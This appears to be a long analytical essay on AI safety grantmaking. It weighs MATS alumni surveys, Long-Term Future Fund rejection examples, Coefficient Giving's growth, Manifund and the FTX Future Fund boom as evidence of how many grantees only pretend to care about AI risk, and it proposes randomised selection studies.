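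Sempere did not try to judge motives. He imagined that most grantees who failed had taken a reasonable risk, not acted in bad faith. That is plausible, but a web search would turn up much the same results for a sincere researcher who burned out and for someone who never meant to do the work. Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better. This supports looking at an applicant's record, but ability could explain the pattern as well as sincerity could.

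The review is now mostly of historical interest, because it covers less than 3 per cent of the grants the fund has made since 2017, and readers told Sempere at the time that the fund had already changed a lot. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after applications had closed, so the fund reopened them for two weeks. Comparing late applicants with early ones might have shown whether the extra money attracted weaker projects, a question still relevant to funders whose budgets grow suddenly, but Sempere's published totals don't separate the two groups.

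Follow-up also takes time that funders rarely have. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a discussion that Linchuan Zhang opened, includes an estimate by one of the fund's managers that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. That works out to about 12 hours of staff time per grant, including time spent on rejected applications. Three hours of follow-up per grant would have used a quarter of that time.

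### Where MATS alumni work

The most detailed figures on careers come from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a fellowship that now places about 120 people per cohort with experienced AI safety researchers. The main programme lasts 12 weeks and in 2026 included a $15,000 stipend, housing and meals. MATS reports that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security.

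An earlier survey shows how much such a figure depends on who answers and what counts as safety work. In 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes about their careers, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (methods for using AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted), and another 29 per cent said they were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4 per cent) reported working on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful.

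About 85 alumni did not reply. The share of all alumni working on alignment would be 36 per cent instead of 78 if none of them did, and 90 per cent if all of them did. The true share is probably not close to either extreme, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys.

Alumni also chose their own categories. People on safety teams at AI companies generally chose alignment and control, and some chose capabilities as well. MATS reports that three alumni of the first four programmes put themselves under capabilities. One worked on both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic, and another only on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general ability. The third worked with start-ups that were meant to improve AI safety. A stricter definition might have put that person under safety and some people from the safety teams under capabilities.

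With so few people, small decisions about whom to count change the result. MATS first put the share doing capabilities work at 7 per cent, then removed two people who had not completed the programme in the period and two who had answered late. Including the two late respondents would make it 4.1 per cent.

Someone from MATS gave a less favourable figure in a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, writing that MATS's long-term career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in a capabilities job. In the 2024 survey the ratio was 56 to one, or 35 to one without the independent researchers. If 80 per cent of alumni work in safety, a ratio of eight to one would put about 10 per cent in capabilities.

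MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, but it gives no response rate and warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Adding up its cohort figures for 106 respondents gives about 95 per cent working at an AI safety organisation and 81 per cent at a leading AI company. At least three-quarters must therefore be in both categories, presumably because MATS counts some AI companies as safety organisations. The accompanying text gives a lower range for safety organisations, from 50 to over 80 per cent. Funders could not tell from these figures how many alumni were trying to make AI safer.

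MATS also tracks publications, which gives a rough check on whether survey respondents are typical. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that 146 of 199 fellows (73 per cent) from cohorts 5.0 to 7.1 had published something since the programme. Among the 63 people from those cohorts who answered the survey, 78 per cent said they had. Respondents were therefore only slightly more likely to have published than the rest, although the two sources may count publications differently. The comparison doesn't show whether respondents were also more likely to have stayed in AI safety.

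### What staying or leaving reveals

When AI safety jobs pay well, even a perfect count of who stayed in the field would be weak evidence of motives, because opportunists have little reason to leave. Staying is better evidence of sincerity when jobs are scarce, but many sincere people have to leave then too, so leaving is weak evidence of opportunism.

Suppose a programme trains 80 sincere people and 20 opportunists. In good times, 80 per cent of the sincere people and 70 per cent of the opportunists stay in the field. In bad times, 30 per cent of the sincere people and 10 per cent of the opportunists stay.

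| | Opportunists' share of those who stay | Opportunists' share of those who leave |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs are plentiful and well paid | 18% | 27% |
| Jobs are scarce | 8% | 24% |

Opportunists make up 20 per cent of the whole group, and three-quarters of the people who leave in bad times are sincere. A funder who finds out that someone stayed in good times, or left in bad times, therefore learns little about whether that person is sincere.

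Some answers to the 2024 survey are consistent with this. One person had applied for AI safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful and was starting to doubt that it was worth continuing. Another had a university post in a different subject but still thought about alignment research in their spare time. A simple count of careers would include the second person among those who left the field, and may soon include the first.

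Thirty per cent of the alumni in that survey said they would have taken part in MATS without any stipend, then up to $4,800 a month. This seems closer to a measure of sincerity, since it concerns willingness to work for less. But the alumni gave up nothing by saying so afterwards, and a careerist might mean it too, since someone who wants a job at an AI company could sensibly give up three months' pay for a stronger résumé. In the 2025 survey, 30 respondents said that MATS had strengthened their résumé, almost as many as the 32 who said it had improved their skills.

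### Did quality hold up as grants grew?

Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has said that the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same while the technical team's grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. Mendel had the same impression. If they are right, fast growth has not brought in worse grantees so far.

The judgement comes from the foundation's own staff, and neither of them appears to have published a method or figures that outsiders could check. The staff do have better information than anyone else. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that they have watched the results of hundreds of grants since 2015 and that grantees confide in them. But many of the 2025 grants had run for only a few months when Mendel wrote, so much of his estimate must have rested on what staff expected those grants to achieve.

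Such expectations are a poor test of whether standards slipped. If grantmakers fund only projects they expect to produce at least ten units of benefit per dollar, their estimates for funded projects will stay at ten or more however many opportunists learn to write convincing proposals, because convincing proposals get high estimates too. The fall in quality would show up only when somebody compared the estimates with what the projects achieved. Grantmakers can also be too pessimistic. Berger writes that early grants that had a large impact, including those to MATS, did not always look promising at first.

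The average could also stay steady while the mix of funded projects changed. Suppose 10 per cent of spending goes to excellent projects that do ten times as much good as ordinary ones, 80 per cent to ordinary projects and 10 per cent to useless ones. If the useless share doubled to 20 per cent, an increase in the excellent share from 10 to 11 per cent would keep the average almost unchanged. Hazell's claim is about the whole distribution, not just the average, so if it is true, the share of useless grants did not double. But able opportunists can do useful work and sincere researchers can fail, so even this would not show how many grantees were sincere.

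The claim also covers a period when the team grew to three times as many grantmakers while giving away three and a half times as much money, so each grantmaker handled only slightly more money than before. If quality held up, that suggests there were more good projects than the earlier team had time to find. The claim is much weaker evidence about 2026, when Coefficient Giving's spending is growing and its investigations are getting shorter.

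One commenter on the same post thought an old grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight and asked Coefficient Giving to reflect on it publicly. Publishing a few old forecasts, including embarrassing ones, next to the results would let outsiders judge how far to trust the current estimates.

MATS has a somewhat better test, because its mentors rate fellows after working with them. MATS (2026) found that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four recent cohorts. However, mentors helped choose the fellows they rated, and they may compare each fellow with others in the same cohort. If so, the average would stay about the same even as fellows became better or worse.

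### What the records leave out

None of these follow-ups includes a comparison group of rejected applicants. Suppose 80 per cent of MATS alumni work in AI safety. The programme has changed many careers if only 30 per cent of equally good applicants would have done so anyway, but few if 75 per cent would have. Rejected applicants are easy to find, since MATS had about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the applicants had applied before. But MATS did not ask on the form when they had applied, and the data leave out rejected people who never applied again.

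Coefficient Giving's evidence has a similar gap. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by one of its grantmakers, describes a 2023 survey in which 60 per cent of respondents named a programme the foundation was funding among the four main influences on their careers. This suggests that the programmes helped some people into the field. But because the respondents already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, the survey could not show how many participants took the training and then did something else.

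A measure of motive at entry is also missing, although MATS has tried to construct one. In 2026 it asked applicants to rank the risks of AI and scored how closely their answers matched a reference ranking. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* presents this as one way to find out whether applicants are working on AI safety for the right reasons. Mentors shortlisted 15 per cent of applicants with scores in the top fifth and 4 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in predicted shortlisting hardly better than guessing.

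The ranking mainly tests whether applicants agree with MATS, and it is probably as easy to fake as any other questionnaire on AI risk. The fellows it helped choose started only in summer 2026, so nobody can yet compare their scores with their later careers.

Mentors can judge motive better, since they work with a fellow for months. One of the four things they rate is "mission alignment", which is close to what this report calls shared aims. But the four ratings mostly rise and fall together, and a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation. A mentor who admires a fellow's experiments seems to give high marks for commitment too, so an able opportunist would probably be rated well. Applications don't predict the ratings reliably. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application features explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the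 variation in three cohorts, and no feature was a strong predictor in all three.

### A study that would fill the gaps

A funder could create a comparison group by accepting the clearly strong applicants, rejecting the clearly weak ones, and choosing at random among the rest. Because chance alone decided who in this middle group got the money, any later difference between those who got it and those who didn't, beyond what luck would produce, would be an effect of the grant.

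MATS could run such a lottery among applicants near its cut-off. In summer 2026 it put about 63 applicants on a waiting list. If it drew lots for places among those 63 and the 63 weakest applicants who received offers, each cohort would add 63 people to the admitted group and 63 to the group turned away. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 90 people per group to detect a difference between 70 and 50 per cent still working in AI safety, so two cohorts would be enough. Detecting a difference between 70 and 60 per cent would take about 350 people per group, or six cohorts. Mentors would have to give up a few people they had ranked slightly higher, but they would probably not lose much, because applications are poor predictors of mentors' ratings.

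Before the draw, researchers would collect evidence of motive and promise not to show it to the selectors, so that applicants had little reason to fake it. They could ask about other job offers and for dated examples of earlier safety work. They could also pay each applicant a small fee and let them donate part of it in private, much as Deserranno did in Uganda. The selectors would write down how sincere they thought each applicant was. Years later, the researchers could check whether the evidence or the selectors' ratings predicted who kept doing safety work after being offered better-paid work outside the field.

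The researchers would trace everyone through public records rather than rely on a survey, and would contact only those they couldn't find. MATS said in 2024 that information about most alumni's jobs was public. Raters who did not know who had won the draw would read job descriptions and published work and use fixed rules to decide what counted as safety work. They would record each person's employer separately from their work, so that a pretraining engineer at a company known for safety would not automatically count as a safety researcher.

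Some rejected applicants would find money elsewhere, which would make the grant's effect look smaller than it was. If a grant raises the chance of staying in the field by 20 percentage points but 40 per cent of rejected applicants get a similar grant from another funder, the measured difference shrinks to 12 points. Detecting that smaller difference would take nearly three times as many people.

A cheaper version would use decisions that funders have already made. Researchers could compare people just above and just below an old cut-off, provided that crossing it substantially raised their chance of being selected. For MATS, they could use the line between offers and the waiting list. The cut-off for reaching the last stage of selection would not work, because applicants who only just passed it almost never got a place.

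Neither version of the draw would reveal much about the most convincing opportunists, because they would be among the clearly strong applicants, who never enter it. To find them, a funder could pick 50 completed grants at random and pay independent experts to compare what each grantee promised with what they did. If five of the 50 were relabelled work, the share among all the funder's grants would probably be between 3 and 22 per cent.

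## What grantmakers report finding when they check

Funders seldom explain in public why they turned someone down. An explanation takes time to write, may depend on things people said in confidence, and could damage the applicant's reputation. A rare exception comes from Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund who writes as Linch. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, gave nine anonymised examples of problems that he and his colleagues had met. (Longtermist funders try to improve the distant future, often by reducing the risk of catastrophes from AI or engineered diseases.)

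Linch changed some details, merged some cases, and chose examples that were interesting or involved a risk of harm, so the examples don't show how common each problem is. Many of the projects later got money from another funder or a private donor.

### What the applications hid

Linch doesn't record how many hours any check took, so the last column describes the work involved.

| What the application hid | What exposed it | What the check took |
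|---|---|---|
| A "new" line of research was common in its field | A respected scientist in a neighbouring field | Asking around for someone qualified |
| Fashionable terms covered what looked like ordinary machine learning research | Close reading | Discussion among several fund managers |
| The applicant's published work lacked rigour | An acquaintance in the same broad field | Asking around, and asking colleagues to vouch for the acquaintance |
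| An earlier grant had produced nothing, or only mediocre work | The fund's own experience of that grant | Little beyond looking at the results |
| The project's leader had serious problems of competence | Another funder that had rejected the project | A request to that funder |
| The applicant had, for example, plagiarised, faked data or broken contracts | A rumour, then an investigation | Probably the most work of all |

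One academic falsely claimed to be doing something new. None of the fund's managers knew the academic's field, so they could not have caught the false claim by reading the proposal more carefully. Linch sees this as a problem of character, not competence. That may be right, since academics should know what is common in their own fields. But someone who exaggerates a project's novelty may still care a great deal about catastrophic risk.

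The application full of fashionable terms most resembles the case of the professor who relabels his image recognition work. It came with endorsements from members of the community, which are weak evidence when the applicant has chosen them. After reading it carefully, Linch and his colleagues still could not tell how the work differed from research that makes models more capable. This does not prove relabelling, because the applicant might have had a good answer that the proposal left out. Linch considers the case borderline between a problem of character and one of competence.

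Linch says mediocre results from an earlier grant may be the most common reason for rejection on the list. Another applicant sounded clever but had produced nothing with an earlier grant, not even a negative result, and had not explained why. These problems were probably the easiest to find for a funder that had supported the applicant before, but a new donor reading the same application would see only a promising proposal. Funders also can't learn much about an applicant's motives from poor results.

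Plagiarism and faked data are much clearer evidence of dishonesty. But they don't prove that the applicant is indifferent to AI risk, because a sincere person may cheat to keep a project going. A funder should refuse the grant whether or not the applicant is sincere, since she could not trust the results.

Deceit explains only a small part of the fund's rejections. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, Linch (2022) writes that the main reason is that a project's expected results don't justify its cost. When the fund seriously considered a project and rejected it, he reports, the usual reason was that the applicant seemed wrong for the work. He also suspected that more than half of applications failed at first sight because they had no plausible way of improving the long-term future. Some rejected applicants may have been opportunists with little ability, but the fund would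 have rejected them without needing to find out, so its reasons for rejection can't be used to work out how many opportunists applied.

### Mistaken worries and mistaken trust

In one of the nine cases, Linch noticed what he called yellow flags in an applicant's history and began to investigate, but soon learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. When he followed up later, he was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. He offers this as an example of how caution can do more harm than good. He could learn this only because a less cautious grantmaker had funded the project. If every funder had shared his worries, the project might never have happened, and the worries would still have seemed sensible.

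Some donors made the opposite mistake and assumed, without asking, that the fund would support certain projects. They told another manager at the fund that they had supported these projects themselves because they could pay sooner. The manager found that the fund had already rejected several of them, and doubted that it would have approved some of the others.

### What should funders tell each other?

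In the discussion of Linch's post, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested a private channel where grantmakers could ask one another about applicants. Linch was already working on something similar and described what he thought one funder should tell another.

He would not tell another funder that a proposal had fallen below his fund's standard, or pass on criticism of published work that the funder could judge for itself. He would also keep secrets, such as a family tragedy that had stopped someone from finishing a project. But he would mention earlier grants, his opinion of unpublished results, and what an outside expert had said about work in an unfamiliar field. He would share what he had learned about an applicant's character if his sources agreed, and only his own conclusion if they didn't. He admitted he was somewhat cynical about whether other funders had the time and skill to discover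 these things themselves.

Sharing a conclusion without the evidence protects the source but leaves the second funder with nothing to check. She may not be able to tell whether "serious concerns" means faked data or a quarrel between former colleagues.

A commenter called Yellow objected that Linch's reasons for not publishing such judgements were also reasons not to share them privately. An opinion can come to be accepted as fact in private too, and the applicant has no chance to respond. Yellow thought funders should expose plagiarism and faked data publicly, but that each funder should form its own view on matters of opinion, such as whether someone's work is rigorous. Someone who had failed once with a small grant should be free to try again elsewhere, as in other professions. Funders would then use private warnings only for a few cases in between, such as repeated failure to deliver.

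Another commenter was uncomfortable with grantmakers telling one another things they would not tell the applicant. Telling applicants more would also let them correct mistakes. But Linch said that giving more feedback would require about three times the fund's grantmaking capacity, and that other tasks came first.

Sharing judgements can also spread errors. In the earlier calculation, three funders who decided independently missed, between them, about 3 per cent of good projects and funded 27 per cent of bad ones. If two of them copied the first, the three would fund only 10 per cent of bad projects but miss 30 per cent of good ones. One commenter therefore suggested relying on other funders more when they investigate for themselves, and less when they mostly follow one another. A donor who hears of three rejections should ask how many of the funders looked into the project themselves.

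By August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been exchanging information fairly regularly for about a year, though data protection made this hard for most applications. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes talking to grantmakers at other organisations about current grants as an ordinary part of the job. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals asked applicants whether it could share their materials with other possible funders, including more than 20 philanthropists interested in its recommendations. If applicants agree, another funder can at least read the application and form its own opinion.

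A new website, grantmaking.ai, is meant to make more of this information public. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, complains that every funder has to investigate the same projects from scratch, while new donors never hear what experienced grantmakers think. The site's database will combine facts about projects with comments and endorsements. Brooks planned to publish all applications, reviews and decisions for its first $1 million round of small grants.

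Publishing reviews lets applicants reply, but it may also discourage reviewers from criticizing them, which would leave donors with mostly praise. Brooks acknowledges that public criticism could harm people, and that applicants might game the site or turn it into a popularity contest. In April 2026 the team had not decided how to handle negative comments. One option was to show them only to verified funders, which would bring back much of the secrecy that Yellow disliked.

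### How many failures are acceptable?

Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, doubted that his organisation should spend much effort on avoiding projects that others had rejected. Manifund had made roughly 20 grants by August 2023 and had consulted other funders, the Long-Term Future Fund or Lightspeed, on two of them. Chen thought consultation was worthwhile for grants above about $50,000, but not for smaller ones, because each enquiry interrupts another busy grantmaker and makes the applicant wait for the slowest reply. Funders that work in rounds can consult with less effort by sending one another a list of, say, 40 names.

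Chen compared grantmaking with investing in early-stage startups. An investor can accept 99 failures if the hundredth company becomes the next Facebook, and missing that one is the worst mistake. Jeff Kaufman, another participant in the discussion, replied that an investor can lose only the money, while a bad grant can do harm. For example, a grantee might represent the field badly in public or handle dangerous information carelessly.

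Chen answered with two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest are worth about nothing, so funding them all yields +600. In the second, two are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, so funding them all yields −1,000. He agreed that careful selection would matter in the second set. The table adds the average result of a check that stops 75 per cent of the harmful projects but loses 40 per cent of the excellent ones.

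| Projects other than the duds | Fund everything | Fund what passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| One at +1,000, four at −100 | +600 | +500 |
| Two at +1,000, three at −1,000 | −1,000 | +450 |

The same check is harmful in the first set and very valuable in the second. So the case for strict checks depends on how bad the worst projects are and how often checks lead funders to mistake an excellent project for a bad one.

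Chen's calculation also leaves out what the money could have done elsewhere. The first set yields an average of 6 units of good per project, so funding everything is a mistake even in that set if the money for each grant would do more than 6 units elsewhere.

Chen believes that the best projects are much better than the worst are bad, and that the best often look unpromising at first. He gave one example, the success of Manifold, which he founded. Manifold looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied to Alexander's grant programme, and two other funders had turned it down, but Alexander supported it.

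*Reviewing AI safety regranting*, by Manifund staff member Richardson, also describes three Manifund grants. Two regrantors together gave $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. ChinaTalk was short of money partly because philanthropists knew little about China or feared the politics. Its Substack audience then grew from 26,000 to 51,000. In this case, other funders' reluctance was not a sign of a hidden defect. But Richardson picked these grants as successes, so they cannot show how much harm the worst grants did.

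The research group Timaeus got its early grant quickly, but one of the four regrantors who supported it, Evan Hubinger, had already mentored its co-founder Jesse Hoogland at MATS. Hubinger had therefore seen Hoogland work before there was any application, whereas a stranger would have had to earn his trust some other way.

Linch noticed that the grantmakers who know enough to judge an applicant often have personal ties to that applicant, so a committee that excludes them makes worse decisions. He decided to recuse himself always from applications by romantic partners, and usually from those by housemates, colleagues and close friends. For weaker ties, he would normally disclose the connection and still take part.

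Hurried decisions also make it easier for opportunists to get funded. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* advises funders not to encourage people to delay proposals until they are urgent. It also recommends asking other grantmakers what they know, though they may have to keep some of it confidential. The writer says many of his points come from reasoning, not experience.

### Decisions close to the line

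Even with plenty of time, a grantmaker may gain little from investigating further. Linch wrote in 2022 that more work on an application would rarely change the decision. Most borderline projects are neither very good nor very bad, so a wrong decision about them matters little. He would reserve long investigations for projects that might do great good or great harm, and only where more work could reveal which.

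In a later post, the Long-Term Future Fund described nine fictionalised projects based on applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. They included:

- $60,000 for six months of independent research on deception in language models
- $65,000 for three people to spend three months building a test of whether language models pursue goals
- $50,000 for a year of building an AI safety community in South-East Asia
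- $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave
- $6,000 for an engineer with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs

Nothing in the descriptions suggests bad faith. The applicants have publications, workshops or growing organisations to their names, and the weekend researcher is open about having another job. The fund published the descriptions to show donors what more money would buy, so it had reason to describe the applicants favourably. It did not say which projects it had accepted, and a commenter complained about this. Still, anyone who tries to guess which ones were funded will see that these decisions have little to do with detecting impostors.

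Funders often turn down good applications because they lack money or time. In November 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published examples of promising applications that it had rejected for lack of money. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that Alexander's programme received 654 applications and funded 42. The programme refused some good ideas because it could not examine them closely enough, and others because of conflicts of interest or a lack of money. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject or delay plausible proposals because it had too few people to assess them.

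According to Manifund's guide to AI safety funders, one Coefficient Giving programme automatically filters out submissions that are off topic or appear to be written by AI. The filter saves staff time but carries the same risk of false alarms as NIH's detection software.

### How often grantmakers notice deceit

Hazell spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, and found that people trying to "bamboozle" him were far less of a problem than he had feared. The vast majority of the people he dealt with seemed relatively honest and well-intentioned. But he warned that "there are grifters out there" and that a grantmaker has to learn to recognise them.

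Hazell's testimony is useful because he met many applicants, but he could count only the deceivers he noticed. In the lie-detection experiments described earlier, people recognised about half of all lies. If Hazell did equally well and caught 5 per cent of applicants deceiving him, about 10 per cent were actually doing so.

Hazell's own career suggests that needing money is not a reliable sign of insincerity. He took the job at Coefficient Giving partly because it was the only AI safety job open to him and he was running out of savings. He soon came to believe the work was valuable, and in 2026 he left to join another AI safety funder.

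## Accounts from the funding booms of 2022 and 2026

Grantmakers like Hazell read applications that outsiders never see. But other people in the field may hear about imitation first, because someone who has fooled a grantmaker is more likely to tell friends than to tell the grantmaker. Members of the effective altruism movement have written about imitation mostly during two periods when money for AI safety grew quickly. The first ended abruptly in November 2022, and the second is still under way.

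### The FTX Future Fund

Much of the new money in 2022 came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the main donor to the Future Fund. The fund launched in February and gave the public three weeks to apply. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including about $20 million for work on AI, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022).

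The public call drew over 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 69, or 4 per cent. Its staff were more enthusiastic about regranting, which Manifund also uses, and gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to make grants. Staff approved these grants by default. They usually reviewed each one in less than 72 hours, checking mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. This left regrantors largely responsible for judging whether a recipient was sincere. The fund also paid regrantors partly by the volume of their grants, which gave them a reason to overlook doubts.

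Speed had advantages. One regrantor offered to fund a law student, Braden Leach, to work on biosecurity policy, and the fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to choose it over a law firm's offer.

Beckstead and colleagues saw few regrants that looked wasteful. They thought they would probably have made about 80 per cent of all regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. Regrants totalled about $31 million, so roughly $6 million went to projects that the staff might not have chosen. The programme was supposed to find good projects that the staff would have missed, so the $6 million is not an estimate of money lost to opportunists.

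The boom ended before anyone could see how most of the grantees turned out. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the people running the Future Fund resigned, citing doubts about the "legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded it. According to a New York Times tally published in The Seattle Times, Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put more than $530 million into over 70 AI companies, research groups and individuals, including at least $500 million invested in Anthropic. Some grantees had received only part of their money, and some feared that FTX's creditors would demand it back.

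### What people heard in 2022

In April 2022, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum warned that easy money was attracting people who only pretended to care. The user had seen people online recommend grants they had won by faking interest in a cause, and had heard of chat groups for gaming the application process. One attraction was the Atlas Fellowship, which offered $50,000 scholarships with no conditions. The Future Fund gave the fellowship $5 million, enough for 100 such scholarships if spent on nothing else.

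When readers asked for evidence, the author admitted that it consisted of hearsay, anecdotes and conversations, and that the behaviour was not yet common. The post had already said that this was not yet an actual problem, and that sincere people still far outnumbered those padding their CVs. The author also conceded that drawing attention to the behaviour might make it worse, and other pretenders could indeed learn from such a warning where to apply for grants.

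The user who argued that opportunists would eventually take over had slightly better evidence. Several people had told this user they had heard others say that using a few of the right words would get you free things. A grantee with substantial funding from one or more large donors had also acknowledged to the user that the project was tenuously justified at best by the donors' own priorities. This resembles relabelling, but the grantee may have described the project accurately to donors who didn't read closely, and the user expected the project to do a lot of good anyway.

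MacAskill (2022), a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, was on the Future Fund's team. His *EA and the current funding situation* gave a longer list of the dangers of new money. He worried that visible extravagance would put off people with strong moral motives, that people would come to believe whatever helped them get funded, and that rejected applicants would feel resentful. He also thought that easy money might keep mediocre projects going and that some projects might do harm. He did not list impostors as a separate danger, though he thought that some of the harmful projects people had told him about were attempts to gain power.

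One commenter replied that he had left out the biggest danger, which was that money would attract people more willing to deceive. The commenter thought it plausible that within five years somebody's full-time job would be to study the tastes of a particular leader of the movement and work out how to get money from him. The commenter added that researchers at many universities already spend much of their lunchtime conversation on how to impress grant committees.

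MacAskill was more afraid of spending too little. He calculated that a $200 place at an introductory retreat would pay for itself if it had more than one chance in 500,000 of inspiring someone to earn and donate $100 million. By that reasoning, a few freeloaders at a retreat hardly matter. But his main evidence that such donors appear was Bankman-Fried. He wrote that Bankman-Fried's fortune, which was gone six months later, would make the average pledge worth $2 million even if nobody else among the roughly 7,000 people who had taken a well-known giving pledge ever gave anything.

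### Frugality stops working as a signal

The movement once needed few checks on people's motives because it had little to offer them. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill co-founded, at first paid its staff £15,000 a year and worked from a poorly lit basement. MacAskill lent it his life savings of £7,000 so that it could pay them. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, argued that because joining used to mean giving up money and social standing, most people who joined had probably thought hard and become convinced. By 2022, it was no longer safe to assume this.

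Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied to Rosenfeld that living cheaply had once been good evidence of altruism because few people would fake it, "but that signal no longer works". He didn't think this was entirely bad, because frugality had led people to waste hours saving small sums, made some feel guilty until they burned out, and kept away people who had dependants or wanted an ordinary middle-class life.

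Signalling theory suggests why the signal failed, which Todd did not explain in detail. At £15,000 a year an opportunist had almost nothing to gain, so low pay deterred opportunists and nobody had to examine how anyone lived. Once grants paid for a comfortable life, a sincere researcher could reasonably spend more on a cleaner or a taxi to save time for work, so living comfortably was no longer evidence against her sincerity. An opportunist could still live cheaply and save the rest of his grant.

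Todd suggested some replacements:

- intense interest in how to do good
- close focus on the most important problem
- attempting unconventional projects that might well fail
- giving away at least 10 per cent of one's income

He admitted that it was difficult to find signals that were both hard to fake and easy to explain. Only the donations leave a record that a funder can easily check. Attempting risky projects is a real sacrifice if the researcher bears the loss when they fail, but much less of one if a grant covers her salary. Another participant objected to rewarding intense interest, because people can endlessly discuss how to do good without helping anyone.

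### The same unease in 2026

In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe (2026) wrote that feelings he had before FTX collapsed were coming back. He recalled that getting funded then had basically required only that "you had a pulse and sounded like an EA". The Future Fund rejected 96 per cent of applications to its public call, which doesn't fit that description. But applications close to the fund's priorities did much better, and the fund did not report how many people its regrantors turned away. When a commenter pointed out that charities working on poverty and animal welfare had remained short of money, Rowe agreed that he had generalised too much.

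Most of his essay is about his own motives. He was leaving his job to start a charity with a narrow aim, which he and others had estimated would do the most good. Meanwhile he was being offered jobs that paid far more than he needed and had no clear benefit for the world, and he felt daily pressure to move to San Francisco. He in effect tested his own sincerity by imagining those options at his current pay and without the closeness to power, and found that they lost all their appeal.

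Rowe also met more newcomers who seemed to want an introduction to his richer friends. In a comment on the essay, James Özden wrote that he had seen a growing number of people and organisations "functionally cosplaying being interested in EA" to improve their chances of funding. He had been writing about the dangers of high pay since before FTX collapsed, so he may have been quicker than most to notice such people. The number of imitators can also grow without their share of newcomers growing. If 5 per cent of newcomers are imitators and the number of newcomers doubles, Özden will meet twice as many imitators.

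Another commenter, Denkenberger, disagreed that the new money was the problem. He thought there were probably thousands of well-qualified people in or near the movement who had been unable to get a job in it. He estimated that each job attracts something like 30 to 300 applicants, so someone who applies for 20 jobs may easily get none. This suggests that employers can be selective even while some donors struggle to spend their money. But it doesn't show that they select sincere people, and strong competition also gives applicants a reason to rehearse their answers.

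Others expected more trouble from self-deception and weak work than from fraud. One reply in 2022 described how an honest person can gradually become a grifter. He works hard, one of his projects fails, and he finds he can still look successful by distorting the truth a little. The writer thought many such people are not malicious, just not quite good enough at their jobs. Funders could make the first small lie less tempting by treating honest failure well. MacAskill praised No Lean Season, a development charity that closed and published its reasons after a trial found less impact than the charity had hoped for.

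When an Anthropic listing was still a rumour, another forum user wrote that conflicts of interest were more worrying than a student who faked an interest to get a free trip. Organisations that hope for money from AI company staff may stop criticising those companies, and grantmakers who advise the staff may avoid recommending groups that want AI development to pause. These changes could happen without anyone lying or even noticing, and could affect far more money than the student's trip.

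In *Preparing for a Flush Future*, Anschell (2026) wrote that as giving grows, organisations may want to spend more on legal compliance, conflict-of-interest policies, and checks on whether prospective hires have a history of harassment or other misconduct. He also recommended asking how an action would look in the New York Times. None of this tests whether someone cares about AI risk, but most of it is easier to check than motive and would also protect a funder against a sincere person who behaves badly. Anschell planned to tell his university group that paid jobs in the field may multiply before they graduate. That is useful to sincere students, though Deserranno's experiment in Uganda suggests that emphasising the rewards could put some of them off.

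### How many imitators lie behind the stories?

The accounts from the two booms rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Account | Evidence | Imitators identified |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of April 2022 | Hearsay, anecdotes and conversations | None |
| Argument of 2022 that opportunists would take over | Second-hand remarks and a talk with one grantee | Possibly one, unnamed |
| Rowe, 2026 | His own temptations, job offers and encounters | None |
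| Özden, 2026 | His own impression of people and organisations | Several, unnamed |

These people are unlikely to all be mistaken, so some imitation almost certainly happens. It is hard to estimate how much from their accounts, because many people can hear about the same impostor. Suppose only ten people have won grants by pretending, each boasts to 20 friends, and each friend repeats the story to ten others. If all the listeners are different people, 2,200 people have heard about a successful impostor. In a small field, everyone could know such a story even if fewer than 1 per cent of grantees were impostors.

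Writers also repeat one another. The forum post that prompted this comment about conflicts of interest quoted the warning of April 2022 at length, so it added little evidence about how many people were pretending. Impostors who never boast don't appear in these accounts, and people have little reason to write about sincere applicants who win grants on merit.

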